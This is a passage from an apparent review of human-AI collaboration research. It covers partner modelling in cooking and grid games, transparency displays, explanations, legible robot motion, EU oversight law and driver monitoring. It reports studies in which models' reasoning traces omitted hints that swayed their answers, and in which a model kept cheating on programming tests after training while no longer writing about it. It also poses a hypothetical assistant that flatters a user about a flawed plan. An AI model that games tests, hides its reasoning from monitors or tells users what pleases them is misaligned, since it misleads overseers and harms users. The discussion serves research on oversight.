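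None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on these tasks. GPT-4o answered 83.2% of the exam questions correctly without the methods and 83.4% with the best one. Llama's score fell from 71.4% to between 69.6% and 71.0%, depending on the method. The methods improved GPT-4o's scores in emotional-support conversations, but when 100 people compared replies in such conversations, the gains were often too small to notice.

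This supports Yin and colleagues, though it is hard to show the value of modelling a user with exam questions, because a physics problem has the same answer whoever asks it. Editing a document depends more on what the user wants, but the methods didn't reliably help there either. Simulated users may also be easier to understand than real ones, in which case a better user model would help less.

### The cooking-game dispute

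Researchers who measure how well the team performs often use *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it, and both earn the same points for each delivery. The kitchens are cramped, so cooks who misjudge each other get in each other's way.

An agent can be trained for this game through self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. Self-play had produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained this way cooperated badly with people, because they had learned habits that only suit a partner with the same habits. For example, two copies might both learn to circle the counter clockwise, and then block a person who walks the other way. They also recorded people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and had a new agent practise with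 that model. The new agent did better with real people than the self-play agents did.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained a group of self-play agents from different random starting points and saved copies at several stages, so the group included beginners as well as experts. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent never saw a person play, yet people preferred it as a partner.

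The two sides disagree about what an agent has to know about people. If people have habits that artificial partners never show, training with varied artificial partners can't replace recordings of real play. If self-play fails only because the agent gets used to one partner, a wide enough range of partners should fix it. Varied artificial partners also have practical advantages, since recordings take time and money to collect and may not carry over to another game.

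Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches in their grid game. Both kinds of agent did significantly better with people than a self-play agent did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Human data therefore gave no clear advantage in that game, although wrong assumptions about people might do more harm in a cramped kitchen than on an open grid.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent not only with many artificial partners but also in many computer-generated kitchens. The partners had developed different habits. For example, a partner holding an onion below a pot might move left or go straight for the pot, depending on how its training had turned out.

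The researchers then had 73 people play with this agent and five others in two kitchens. The new agent earned the highest scores, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in those kitchens.

This agent had also learned to predict what the game would look like a moment later. That depends partly on the partner's next move, so the prediction task pushes the agent to model its partner. The researchers could estimate an AI partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. Without the prediction task, the agent did worse with unfamiliar AI partners. An agent trained without human data, as Strouse and colleagues proposed, can therefore still model its partner.

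The original dispute remains unresolved because none of the six agents had practised with a model of human play. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents trained with imperfect artificial partners. The training carried over to play with people, but scores were generally lower than when two AI agents played together. The researchers attributed this to differences in how much people had played before.

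These studies mostly test how well an agent does with a stranger. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed pairs over repeated games and found that two people improved together, while a person and an AI agent stayed at about the same level. The two people had to work out a strategy from nothing, so they may have had more room to improve. But the flat scores show that human-AI teams don't automatically improve with experience together.

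### Modelling what people believe about the AI

An agent that practises with a fixed imitation of human play learns to expect people to behave the same way whatever it does. Yu and colleagues argued that people watch their AI partner, guess what it is trying to do and change their plans. In their example, a person and an agent need a fire extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. The person is closer to the hydrant, so an agent that expects her to take the nearest tool makes a long trip to the extinguisher. But if she is watching, the agent can save time by setting off for the hydrant, because she will see this and fetch the extinguisher herself.

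The test of this idea used the grid game, in which each player could reach a star or a triangle. The person earned a bonus only if both players reached the same shape. The players had 20 moves and couldn't send messages. One agent trained by self-play, and a second practised with the model of human behaviour. A third practised with a simulated person who also inferred the agent's goal from its moves and acted on the result. The simulated person used Bayesian inference much like the kitchen robot's. Practising with this partner gave the third agent a second-order model.

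In simulations, this training helped with one kind of partner and hurt with another. When the simulated partner tried to read the agent's intentions, the belief-trained agent averaged 0.77 points a game, compared with 0.66 for the behaviour-trained agent. When the partner ignored those intentions, the belief-trained agent averaged 0.58, compared with 0.63. The training's advantage with real people therefore depended on whether they try to read their partners' intentions.

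In the main experiment, 400 online workers each played 30 games with one of five agents. The belief-trained agent did best, and the behaviour-trained agent did better than the self-play agent. The other two agents had trained with varied artificial partners, one of them using Strouse and colleagues' method. In a simpler version with 300 workers, the belief-trained, behaviour-trained and self-play agents finished in the same order. The differences were statistically significant in both experiments. These results provide some experimental evidence for second-order models, which Ashktorab and colleagues had argued for without any.

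In one layout, the belief-trained agent did better because it moved upwards at the start, which made clear that it was heading for the star. Ten of 12 people went to the star too. The self-play agent moved downwards, which didn't reveal its goal, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same shape as it did. In another layout, most of the agents waited for the person to show a preference, and the belief-trained and self-play agents did almost equally well.

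The belief model was weak at predicting what individual people thought. When workers in a simpler task watched an agent move and guessed which of two goals it was pursuing, they were right only 59% of the time. The model matched their guesses 58% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The agent may have done well mainly because it had learned to move in ways that were easy to interpret, and less because it could predict what each person believed, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

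Yu and colleagues also assume that the way people interpret the AI's behavior doesn't change. But someone who has worked with an agent for a month might notice that it always moves upwards when its goal is the star, and then need a much smaller hint.

### A language model that describes its partner

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a partner model written in plain English. The agent made burgers with a person in a ring-shaped kitchen similar to those in *Overcooked*. Completed orders earned 15 to 25 points, and a missed order or wrong dish lost 10. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, helped the agent choose its actions and write its messages.

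The agent had an optional module for modelling the person. At regular intervals, the module prompted the language model with the history of the game to describe the person's habits and how the agent should adapt to them. In one case, the output described the person as going for the most urgent orders and often preparing the bread first, and recommended that the agent fit in with this. The agent used the description in its later decisions and messages. With the module off, the agent still observed the person's actions but never produced a description of the person.

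The researchers recruited 80 people and kept 68 after removing incomplete data and people who didn't take part properly. Each person played three games with the module on and three with it off. The agents had different colours, but nobody told the participants what the difference was. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups with different rules about messages. Participants sent preset messages by clicking buttons, and the agent could write up to ten words. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

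| Who could send messages | People | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 164 | 165 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 169 | 170 |
| Only the person | 17 | 176 | 169 |
| Neither | 18 | 177 | 181 |

The module didn't significantly change the scores, but it made people agree more strongly that the agent understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also felt they understood the agent slightly better, and the agent's share of the work rose by 2 percentage points. However, Zhang and colleagues reported that participants couldn't accurately identify which agent understood people better.

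Teams without messages scored highest, and teams with messages in both directions scored lowest. Participants found it hard to cook and click buttons at the same time, and many said they ignored the agent's messages and watched what it did. A few also noticed that its messages didn't match its actions. In a slower task, such as planning a week's menus, messages might hurt performance much less.

The ranking of the four groups is uncertain because the groups were small. With the module on, the groups with no messages and two-way messages differed by 16 points, but the standard deviation in the two-way group was 35. A simple t-test on those two groups gives a t-value of about 1.6, below the roughly 2 needed for significance. In their own analysis, which covered both agents and allowed for differences between individuals, Zhang and colleagues found a significant effect of the message rules.

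Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one a game, so there was little two-way conversation to study. The result is better evidence about the effect of giving busy people a chat box than about whether people and AI agents benefit from talking. Yin and colleagues take the low scores with two-way messages as a hint that pretending an AI has theory of mind might hinder teamwork. But the message rules were separate from the theory-of-mind module, which made almost no difference in the two-way group.

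Measuring only each person's best score may also have hidden some effects. Zhang and colleagues used the best of three games because people were still learning and an occasional bad game could distort the results. But if the module mainly prevented bad games, the best score would not show this benefit. For example, an agent that leads to scores of 120, 140 and 175 has a higher best score than one that leads to 150, 160 and 170, although its average is 15 points lower.

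It is also unclear whether the module made the agent a better partner. In a check without people, the agent played with a simple artificial partner and averaged 136 points over ten games with the module on and 115.5 over ten with it off. Zhang and colleagues called the improvement significant, but the scores varied so much that a simple t-test gives a t-value of only about 1.6, below the 2.1 needed for significance with so few games. This module may not have modelled people well enough to help, so the experiment with people can't show that modelling a partner is useless.

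### Newer language model agents

In *DPMT*, a later study, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger benefit in a similar cooking game. Their agent uses two language models. A small, fast one chooses actions, while a larger, slower one estimates what the partner knows about the game, how she likes to work and what she plans to do next. For example, a cook who prefers to finish whole orders alone needs different help from one who only chops vegetables.

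The researchers first tested the agent with a human player who followed a fixed strategy, five times on each of three maps. Without the partner model, the agent's average score fell from 121 to 44 on the first map, from 101 to 23 on the second and from 104 to 9 on the third. An earlier language model agent, which also had no partner model, scored 99, 60 and 87, so much of the fall probably came from removing a part that the new agent's design relied on. Comparing the full agent with the earlier one gives a fairer estimate of the partner model's benefit, although the two agents differ in other ways as well. The gap between them was largest on the second map, which has a narrow passage where partners most often block each other.

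This may also explain why Zhang, Wang and colleagues found so little benefit from their module. Their agent had built-in rules that could run the kitchen without it, so there was less for a partner model to improve. When Li and colleagues tested their agent with 30 people who played however they liked, it again had the highest average scores and ratings, but they reported no significance tests for these comparisons.

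Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to predict how the user would reply. Before showing the user a draft, the assistant predicts their reply and revises the draft up to three times if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied. For example, if a user asks for a short, formal letter and the first draft runs to two pages, the assistant can predict the complaint about length and shorten the letter before the user sees it. The assistant can also ask a question when it lacks information that only the user has.

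During training, a larger language model played the user. It replied to the drafts the assistant showed it and, after the conversation ended, to the drafts the assistant had discarded. The assistant learned to predict both kinds of reply. It solved 79.6% of difficult maths problems, compared with 74.1% for an assistant that had trained on the same tasks but didn't predict replies or revise its drafts.

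Most of that gain remained without prediction training. A version that drafted, predicted and revised in the same way, but wasn't trained to predict replies, solved 77.8%. The other 1.8 points are about the size of the statistical uncertainty in each score. But prediction training raised the score in all six comparisons across maths, programming and writing, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The training also reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in programming and 17% in writing.

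Gong and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from theory-of-mind methods on similar tasks. The results may differ because Zeng and colleagues' assistant learned from replies to its own work, while the retrained models in the earlier study learned from stories about beliefs. This explanation fits Yin and colleagues' view that interaction matters more than test scores. But the assistant learned to predict another language model, whose complaints may be more regular than a person's. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

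### An accurate model with the wrong aim

An AI system can predict a person well and use the prediction against her interests. Suppose a user asks an assistant to review a business plan that badly overestimates sales. The assistant correctly predicts a 90% chance that she will be satisfied if it praises the plan, and a 40% chance if it points out the mistake. If its developers trained it to satisfy users, it will praise the plan. An assistant that wrongly predicted she would prefer criticism would have served her better, because it would have pointed out the mistake.

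The problem here is the assistant's aim, and a better model of the user makes the problem worse. An assistant that aimed to make the business succeed could use the same prediction differently. It would still point out the mistake, but it might start with the parts of the plan that work so that she is more likely to keep reading.

Zeng and colleagues' assistant stops revising its response when it predicts a satisfied reply, but a response can easily satisfy a user without helping her. In the experiments, satisfying the user usually meant helping her too, because the simulated user had reference information about the task and training rewarded correct solutions. A real student who asks for help with a maths problem doesn't know the answer, so a clear but wrong explanation may satisfy her. Even if the assistant predicted her reply accurately, it would then stop revising and give her the wrong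 explanation.

Ratings from users have the same weakness. In the kitchen experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the module made people feel better understood without improving their scores. A developer who chose between the two agents by asking people which one understood them better would pick the one with the module.

Gong and colleagues' controlled comparison gives some indirect evidence of a trade-off. They scored replies in mental-health conversations before and after using methods that raise theory-of-mind scores. Both ways of retraining Llama significantly lowered its ethics score, with the larger drop, 0.35 points, coming from reinforcement learning. By contrast, prompting Llama to take the user's perspective significantly raised its empathy and safety scores, and GPT-4o improved on every quality measured. The study didn't measure flattery or check how accurately the models understood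 each user, so it can't show that the retrained Llama told people what they wanted to hear. But a developer who looked only at theory-of-mind scores would have missed the drop in ethics.

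## Experiments on how an AI system shows its state and intentions

Workers in the factory game learned where Marvin failed by losing money on its mistakes. A designer can spare people some of those losses by having the AI system show what it is doing and why. The system can use a communication channel, such as a display, an explanation or a statement of confidence. People can also infer its intentions from how it moves, which is an observation channel. All of these take attention that a person may need for something else.

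### Three levels of transparency

Suppose a rescue coordinator uses an AI system to plan flights for several drones in the search for a missing hiker. The system sends a drone to the north ridge. Its display could show only the drone's destination and route. It could add the reason for the choice, that the hiker's phone last connected to a mast near the ridge and this drone has the fullest battery. It could also add a forecast that the drone will arrive in six minutes, with a 70% chance of getting there before the fog.

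These additions follow a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. The levels mirror Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, except that they don't have to build on one another. For example, a coordinator in a hurry may need only the destination (Level 1) and the forecast (Level 3).

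Chen and colleagues hoped that people would accept good advice and override bad advice more often when an agent showed more information. They did not expect more information to always increase trust. If the displayed reasons show that the system does not account for wind, for example, the coordinator should trust it less on a windy day.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and a second as a backup. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its projections and uncertainty. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information,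 such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display showed more information, and their workload and response times did not increase. They had a strong reason to check the agent's advice, because someone who always accepted it would have been right on only 62.5% of missions. People may look less carefully at the same display when the agent is wrong once in a hundred missions.

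Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and treated uncertainty as a separate addition to the display. The fullest display again produced the best decisions without adding to workload, but this time participants took longer to respond. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) suggest that participants spent the extra time reading. The new interface put most of the added information in a separate area below the map, as text and sliding bars.

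Adding information can also cancel the benefit of information already shown. In another experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information, such as "1 hour". The reason made people less likely to accept advice complacently and improved their choice of routes. Adding the information's age returned performance to about the level seen without a reason. An hour-old report of fog is ambiguous because the fog may have cleared or thickened since. In a second experiment, which gave participants information about both routes, the reasons had no clear overall benefit.

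### Awareness, workload and performance

Experiments like these have had conflicting results, so *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 of them from safety-critical fields, about half involving military tasks. The effect of showing more of the system's state and intentions depended partly on the person's task.

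| The person's job | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the AI's proposals | 6 | Too few results to tell | No change | Usually more accurate, with mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Usually lower | Usually better |
| Only watch | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Rarely measured |

Only two of the studies found that fuller displays increased workload. In one, the increase came mainly from participants' answers to a question about physical effort, although they were only supervising a robot on a screen. The researchers thought participants might have counted reading the extra text as physical work.

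Skraaning and Jamieson ran the best test with real experts, who were licensed nuclear control room operators. In two experiments, they displayed information about automatic activity next to the components it concerned, and in some conditions the system also announced what it was doing. Operators responded faster to faults and reported lower workload. Feedback about what had failed didn't improve operators' ratings of their own awareness unless it also gave the reason.

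In a third experiment, an automatic agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activities. The extra screens didn't improve awareness or workload, and operators noticed fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't watch the agent and the plant at once, and that the new screens drew their attention away from the plant. But this experiment also changed the kind of automation, so the separate screens may not fully explain the results.

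The review cautiously supports fuller displays. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who weren't experts in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The studies also measured awareness in different ways. In one, people's awareness improved on a test of what they knew about the situation, but not in their own ratings of it. A later experiment in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, tested displays for systems that steer ships away from collisions. The displays affected awareness and task performance but not workload.

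### Accuracy can rise while people catch fewer mistakes

A fuller display can improve average accuracy by making people agree with the AI more often. Suppose the drone system makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. With a basic display, the coordinator accepts 68 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 78 correct decisions. With a fuller display, she accepts 76 of the right ones but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones. She makes 82 correct decisions, although she catches fewer of the system's mistakes. If the mistakes she misses are the dangerous ones, the fuller display has made the search worse.

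Researchers therefore need to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* did so in a task with uncrewed vehicles. With the fuller display, people accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported lower workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. The researchers attributed the faster decisions to their use of icons and graphs, since most earlier studies had added text.

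Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, used a similar task, in which people chose the better of two vehicles for each mission. A program called the Recommender gave wrong advice on 20% of missions. The fuller display included a graph of how the Recommender had calculated each vehicle's scores, so a participant could discover, for instance, that it had overlooked rain on one vehicle's route. This display made decisions faster but no more accurate. When the researchers pooled these results with those of their earlier experiments on the task, fuller displays improved accuracy. The effect may be real but too small or variable to appear in every experiment.

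In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. The information improved participants' decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation. Participants did seem to scrutinise the information more closely when they had to decide without a recommendation. The information may have been more useful for checking a recommendation than for reaching a decision without one.

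### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations are meant to help people tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether they do when people and the AI are about equally accurate, and so have a good chance of correcting each other. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. With the AI's advice, people did better than either they or the AI did alone. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The comparison by Berger and colleagues suggested that explanations may be more useful to people who later find out the right answer.

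Stated confidence could help people more directly, because it can vary from one answer to the next. In their 2025 study of people's confidence in language models, Steyvers and colleagues also rewrote the models' explanations to sound less sure when the model's internal confidence was low and more sure when it was high. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

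The benefit of wording that reflects a model's internal confidence depends on whether that confidence is accurate. If a model is highly confident in a false answer, more honest wording will pass the mistake on to the reader. In ordinary use, a model may also express doubt because its training rewarded a modest tone, so "I think" appears before strong and weak answers alike. Readers who notice this will ignore the phrase.

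Other experiments on stated confidence have had mixed results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people's decisions were no more accurate when they were told whether an automated adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but were more accurate when they were shown more of its reasoning. A person can learn from a confidence label that something might be wrong, but not where to look. In the experiments with a robot squad member that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues reviewed, information about the robot's uncertainty also did not improve awareness any further.

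Parakh, Bowers and Feigh suggest in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust* that some of the disagreement comes from combining two kinds of trust. If the drone system reports that it is unsure about the ridge, the coordinator should rely less on that plan. But she may trust the system more overall, because she has learned that it can detect a weak plan. A single trust score could rise, fall or stay the same depending on which kind of trust she has in mind. Parakh and colleagues have designed a game to separate the two but have not yet reported results.

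### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A user may spot an arithmetic slip or a misread question in the trace. But the trace is a less direct view of how the model reached its conclusion than it seems, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text, and much of the computation that produces each word never appears in writing. Training usually rewards correct final answers, so it encourages steps that help the model reach them but does little to encourage listing everything that influenced the answer.

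In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning trace mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, and their percentages may differ. But the experiment shows that a trace can present a tidy argument for an answer without mentioning what led the model to change it.

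Developers can also make traces less informative by accident. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its trace revealed a plan to cheat on programming tests. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it in its trace. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several AI developers and other institutions concluded that traces are worth monitoring but that future training methods could easily destroy their value.

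A trace also takes a long time to read, and the rescue coordinator can't go through several pages of reasoning before every flight. Even if she did, finding nothing worrying in them would be weak evidence that the plan was sound.

### Agreeing on who does what

An AI system can also tell a person directly which cases to leave to it. In *Interaction of Thoughts*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had 40 students label pictures of things such as dogs, bottles and vans. The researchers had blurred, rotated, cropped or otherwise distorted the pictures, and the AI handled some distortions much better than others.

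The students first labelled 120 pictures alone, and the AI used the results to estimate where it and each student did well. In the next experiment, the students wrote a list of the distortions they thought a person should handle. In the last experiment, the AI also suggested entries, and the system merged the two lists after every 30 pictures. A warning sign then appeared on any picture that matched the list. In effect, the list described the AI's error boundary in a few words, such as "texture" or "edges plus noise".

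With the merged list, students spent over 30% less time per picture, including negotiation, than when they worked alone, and nearly 25% less than when they saw the AI's labels without any list. They were also more accurate with the merged list than with their own lists. On one combination of distortions, the AI performed so poorly that seeing its labels made students less accurate than they were alone, but the lists reversed much of that loss.

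In a final batch, students saw only the pictures on the list, and the AI labelled the rest alone. With the merged list, the team was still more accurate than students who had checked every picture while seeing the AI's labels.

Every student did the three experiments in the same order, so the study doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the merged list from the effect of practice. He and colleagues concluded from a pilot study that they could ignore learning, but randomizing the order would have been a stronger safeguard. They also think that students worked faster partly because they questioned the AI's answers less. Questioning the AI less helps only while the list is right. If the AI changes, or a new kind of distortion appears, students who have stopped checking may not notice.

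Before the method could be used, the AI also needed pictures with known answers to assess itself and its partner. Teams generally produced better lists when the AI could describe its weaknesses more precisely, by naming combinations of distortions rather than only one at a time.

### Movement that reveals a goal

Robots can show their intentions through how they move. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion, which designers had often treated as the same. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and correctly from the motion.

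Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, each about 41 centimetres from a robot's hand, and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. A person who knows this expects the hand to go straight there, so the straight path is the most predictable. But straight reaches for the two cups look much the same at first. If the hand starts by swinging out to the right, a person who doesn't know the goal can tell sooner which cup it will take.

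In Dragan and colleagues' model, the observer assumes that the robot prefers efficient paths, and asks how well the movement so far fits each goal. Here the cups are equally far from the starting point, so the odds in favour of the right cup are

exp(β × (distance left to the left cup − distance left to the right cup)),

where β is how strongly the observer expects efficiency. After 10 centimetres of the straight path, the hand is 1.5 centimetres closer to the right cup than to the left. With a β of 0.5 per centimetre, the observer gives the right cup a probability of 68%. If the hand has swung outwards instead, to a point 6 centimetres to the right and 8 centimetres forward, it is 3.5 centimetres closer to the right cup, and the probability is 85%. The whole detour adds only about a centimetre to the reach.

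Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion by showing people videos in which a dot, a robot or a person moved toward one of two objects. Viewers generally identified the goal sooner from the legible motion, while the predictable motion better matched what they expected once they knew the goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan and other colleagues had people work beside a real robot, collecting the ingredients that matched each cup it fetched. Legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion. Motion that only reached the target and avoided obstacles made coordination harder.

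Legible motion takes a longer path and more time, and too much exaggeration makes the robot's goal harder to infer. If a robot reaching for the right-hand of two cups swings its hand too far to the right, the observer may decide that it isn't reaching for either cup. The robot also has to know which goals the observer is considering. If there were a third cup further to the right, the same swing could make her think the robot was reaching for that one.

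Where motion works, a busy person can understand it without stopping to read. In the cooking game described earlier, many players ignored the agent's messages and watched what it did. The agent in the grid game that moved upwards to reveal its choice of the star was also using legible motion, although nobody had programmed it to. Software without a visible body can do something similar by previewing an action before carrying it out. For example, the drone system could draw the new route on the map a few seconds before the drone turns.

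### More information or more time

The value of an extra line on a display depends on how often it improves a decision, how much harm a mistake does and how long the line takes to read. Suppose the rescue coordinator needs 5 seconds to judge a plan from a basic display and 12 from a full one, and the full display reduces her wrong decisions from 20% to 10%. Because the full display prevents one wrong decision in every ten plans, the extra 7 seconds are worthwhile if a wrong decision wastes more than 70 seconds on average. If each wrong decision wastes a ten-minute flight, the full display saves an average of 53 seconds per plan. But if a new plan arrives every ten seconds, she can't spend 12 seconds on each, however much time a mistake wastes.

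Good design can reduce the reading time. The experiments with icons and the first two nuclear studies suggest using graphics and putting information next to whatever it concerns. Another option is to let people ask for the full display when they need it. When Tatasciore and colleagues tried this, participants chose the full display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when missions seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them a larger share of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate than when either display was fixed.

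People who are asked to choose whether to expand the display probably won't do so unless they already suspect a problem, and the most dangerous recommendation may be a wrong one that looks easy. The system could instead expand the display when its confidence is low or when the case is of a kind it often gets wrong, much like the warning sign in the picture-labelling study. This would save reading time on routine cases but miss the mistakes that the system makes confidently.

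### What European law requires people to understand

The EU's AI Act makes some of these design aims legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks.

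Under Article 14, a system's design must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. The design must also enable them to disregard or override that output, to stop the system and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that a provider that added explanations could make a system look more transparent while making this bias worse.

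These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

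## Experiments on how an AI system observes and questions its partner

Displays, explanations and legible movement help a person model an AI system. To model the person, the system needs information about them. A car can film the driver's eyes, and a chatbot can ask a user what she meant. Filming reduces the person's privacy, questions take up their time, and both methods can fail.

### Estimating attention from eyes, head and hands

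A driver-monitoring camera usually uses infrared so that it can work at night. Its software combines the angle of the driver's head with the position of her pupils to work out where she is looking, then classifies that spot as the road, a mirror, the central screen or something else. Drivers can look away by turning their heads or by moving only their eyes, which Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls "owl" and "lizard" movements. Software that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone behind the steering wheel.

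Cars can also monitor drivers through the steering wheel. Some measure the small twisting force that hands apply to it, and others detect the touch of skin. A force sensor can miss a light grip, and a weight hung from the wheel can fool it. In road tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, cameras were better than wheel sensors at keeping drivers' attention on the road, though a determined driver could still cheat the cameras, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Reveals Camera-Based Driver Monitoring Systems Perform Best but Not Foolproof* (2022).

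The software also needs a rule for how long a driver may look away from the road. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, counts a driver as distracted after a single look away of three to four seconds, or after short glances that add up to 10 seconds within 30. Its protocol treats a long look at a mirror differently from a long look at a passenger. Manufacturers earn no points for warning a driver about looking at a mirror, but they do earn points if automatic braking and lane support become more sensitive while she is looking there. The car can then act on its estimate of her attention without sounding a warning when she checks a mirror, which is part of driving.

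None of these measurements shows that a driver is thinking about the road. In the test-track experiments described earlier, some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. In 2005, Trent Victor, Joanne Harbluk and Johan Engström found that drivers looked more at the centre of the road while doing a demanding listening task, so software that measured only time spent looking ahead would have given them a higher score for attention.

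### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets minimum requirements for cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. UNECE is the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries. The regulation requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and her eyes or head. According to its introduction, current monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

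The table shows the latest a car can respond if the driver looks away and doesn't look back. The distances assume a steady 108 kilometres an hour.

| Time since she looked away | The car must | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 150 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 240 metres |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control immediately | 390 metres |
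| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 540 metres |

A driver who picked up her phone 150 metres from a broken-down truck could therefore reach the truck just as the system was first required to warn her. Manufacturers may make the system warn sooner, and the regulation also requires automatic emergency braking, so the monitoring is not her only protection.

If the driver takes her hands off the wheel, the car must prompt her to put them back within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that she is still watching the road. After glancing away, she counts as visually engaged again only when she has looked back for long enough to suit the situation, and for at least a fifth of a second. A fifth of a second is hardly enough to understand the traffic ahead, so manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing up and down. If the car has to begin an emergency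 stop more than once because she doesn't respond, she can't use the assistance again until she restarts the car.

In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft extension of these rules. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the extension would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation and let her take her hands off the wheel on motorways. The group objects that a driver who looks ahead may still have her mind elsewhere. When her hands are off the wheel, the car also loses one of its two sources of evidence about her.

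During the negotiations, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added permitted uses and was not meant to fix safety problems (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). The working party sent the draft to a vote in June 2026.

### False alerts

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce many false alerts, because drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a car checks a driver 1,000 times and she is distracted during 100 of those checks. If the software is right 90% of the time, whether she is distracted or attentive, it correctly flags 90 distractions and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 attentive moments, so half its alerts are false. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alerts, but it would also miss more real distractions.

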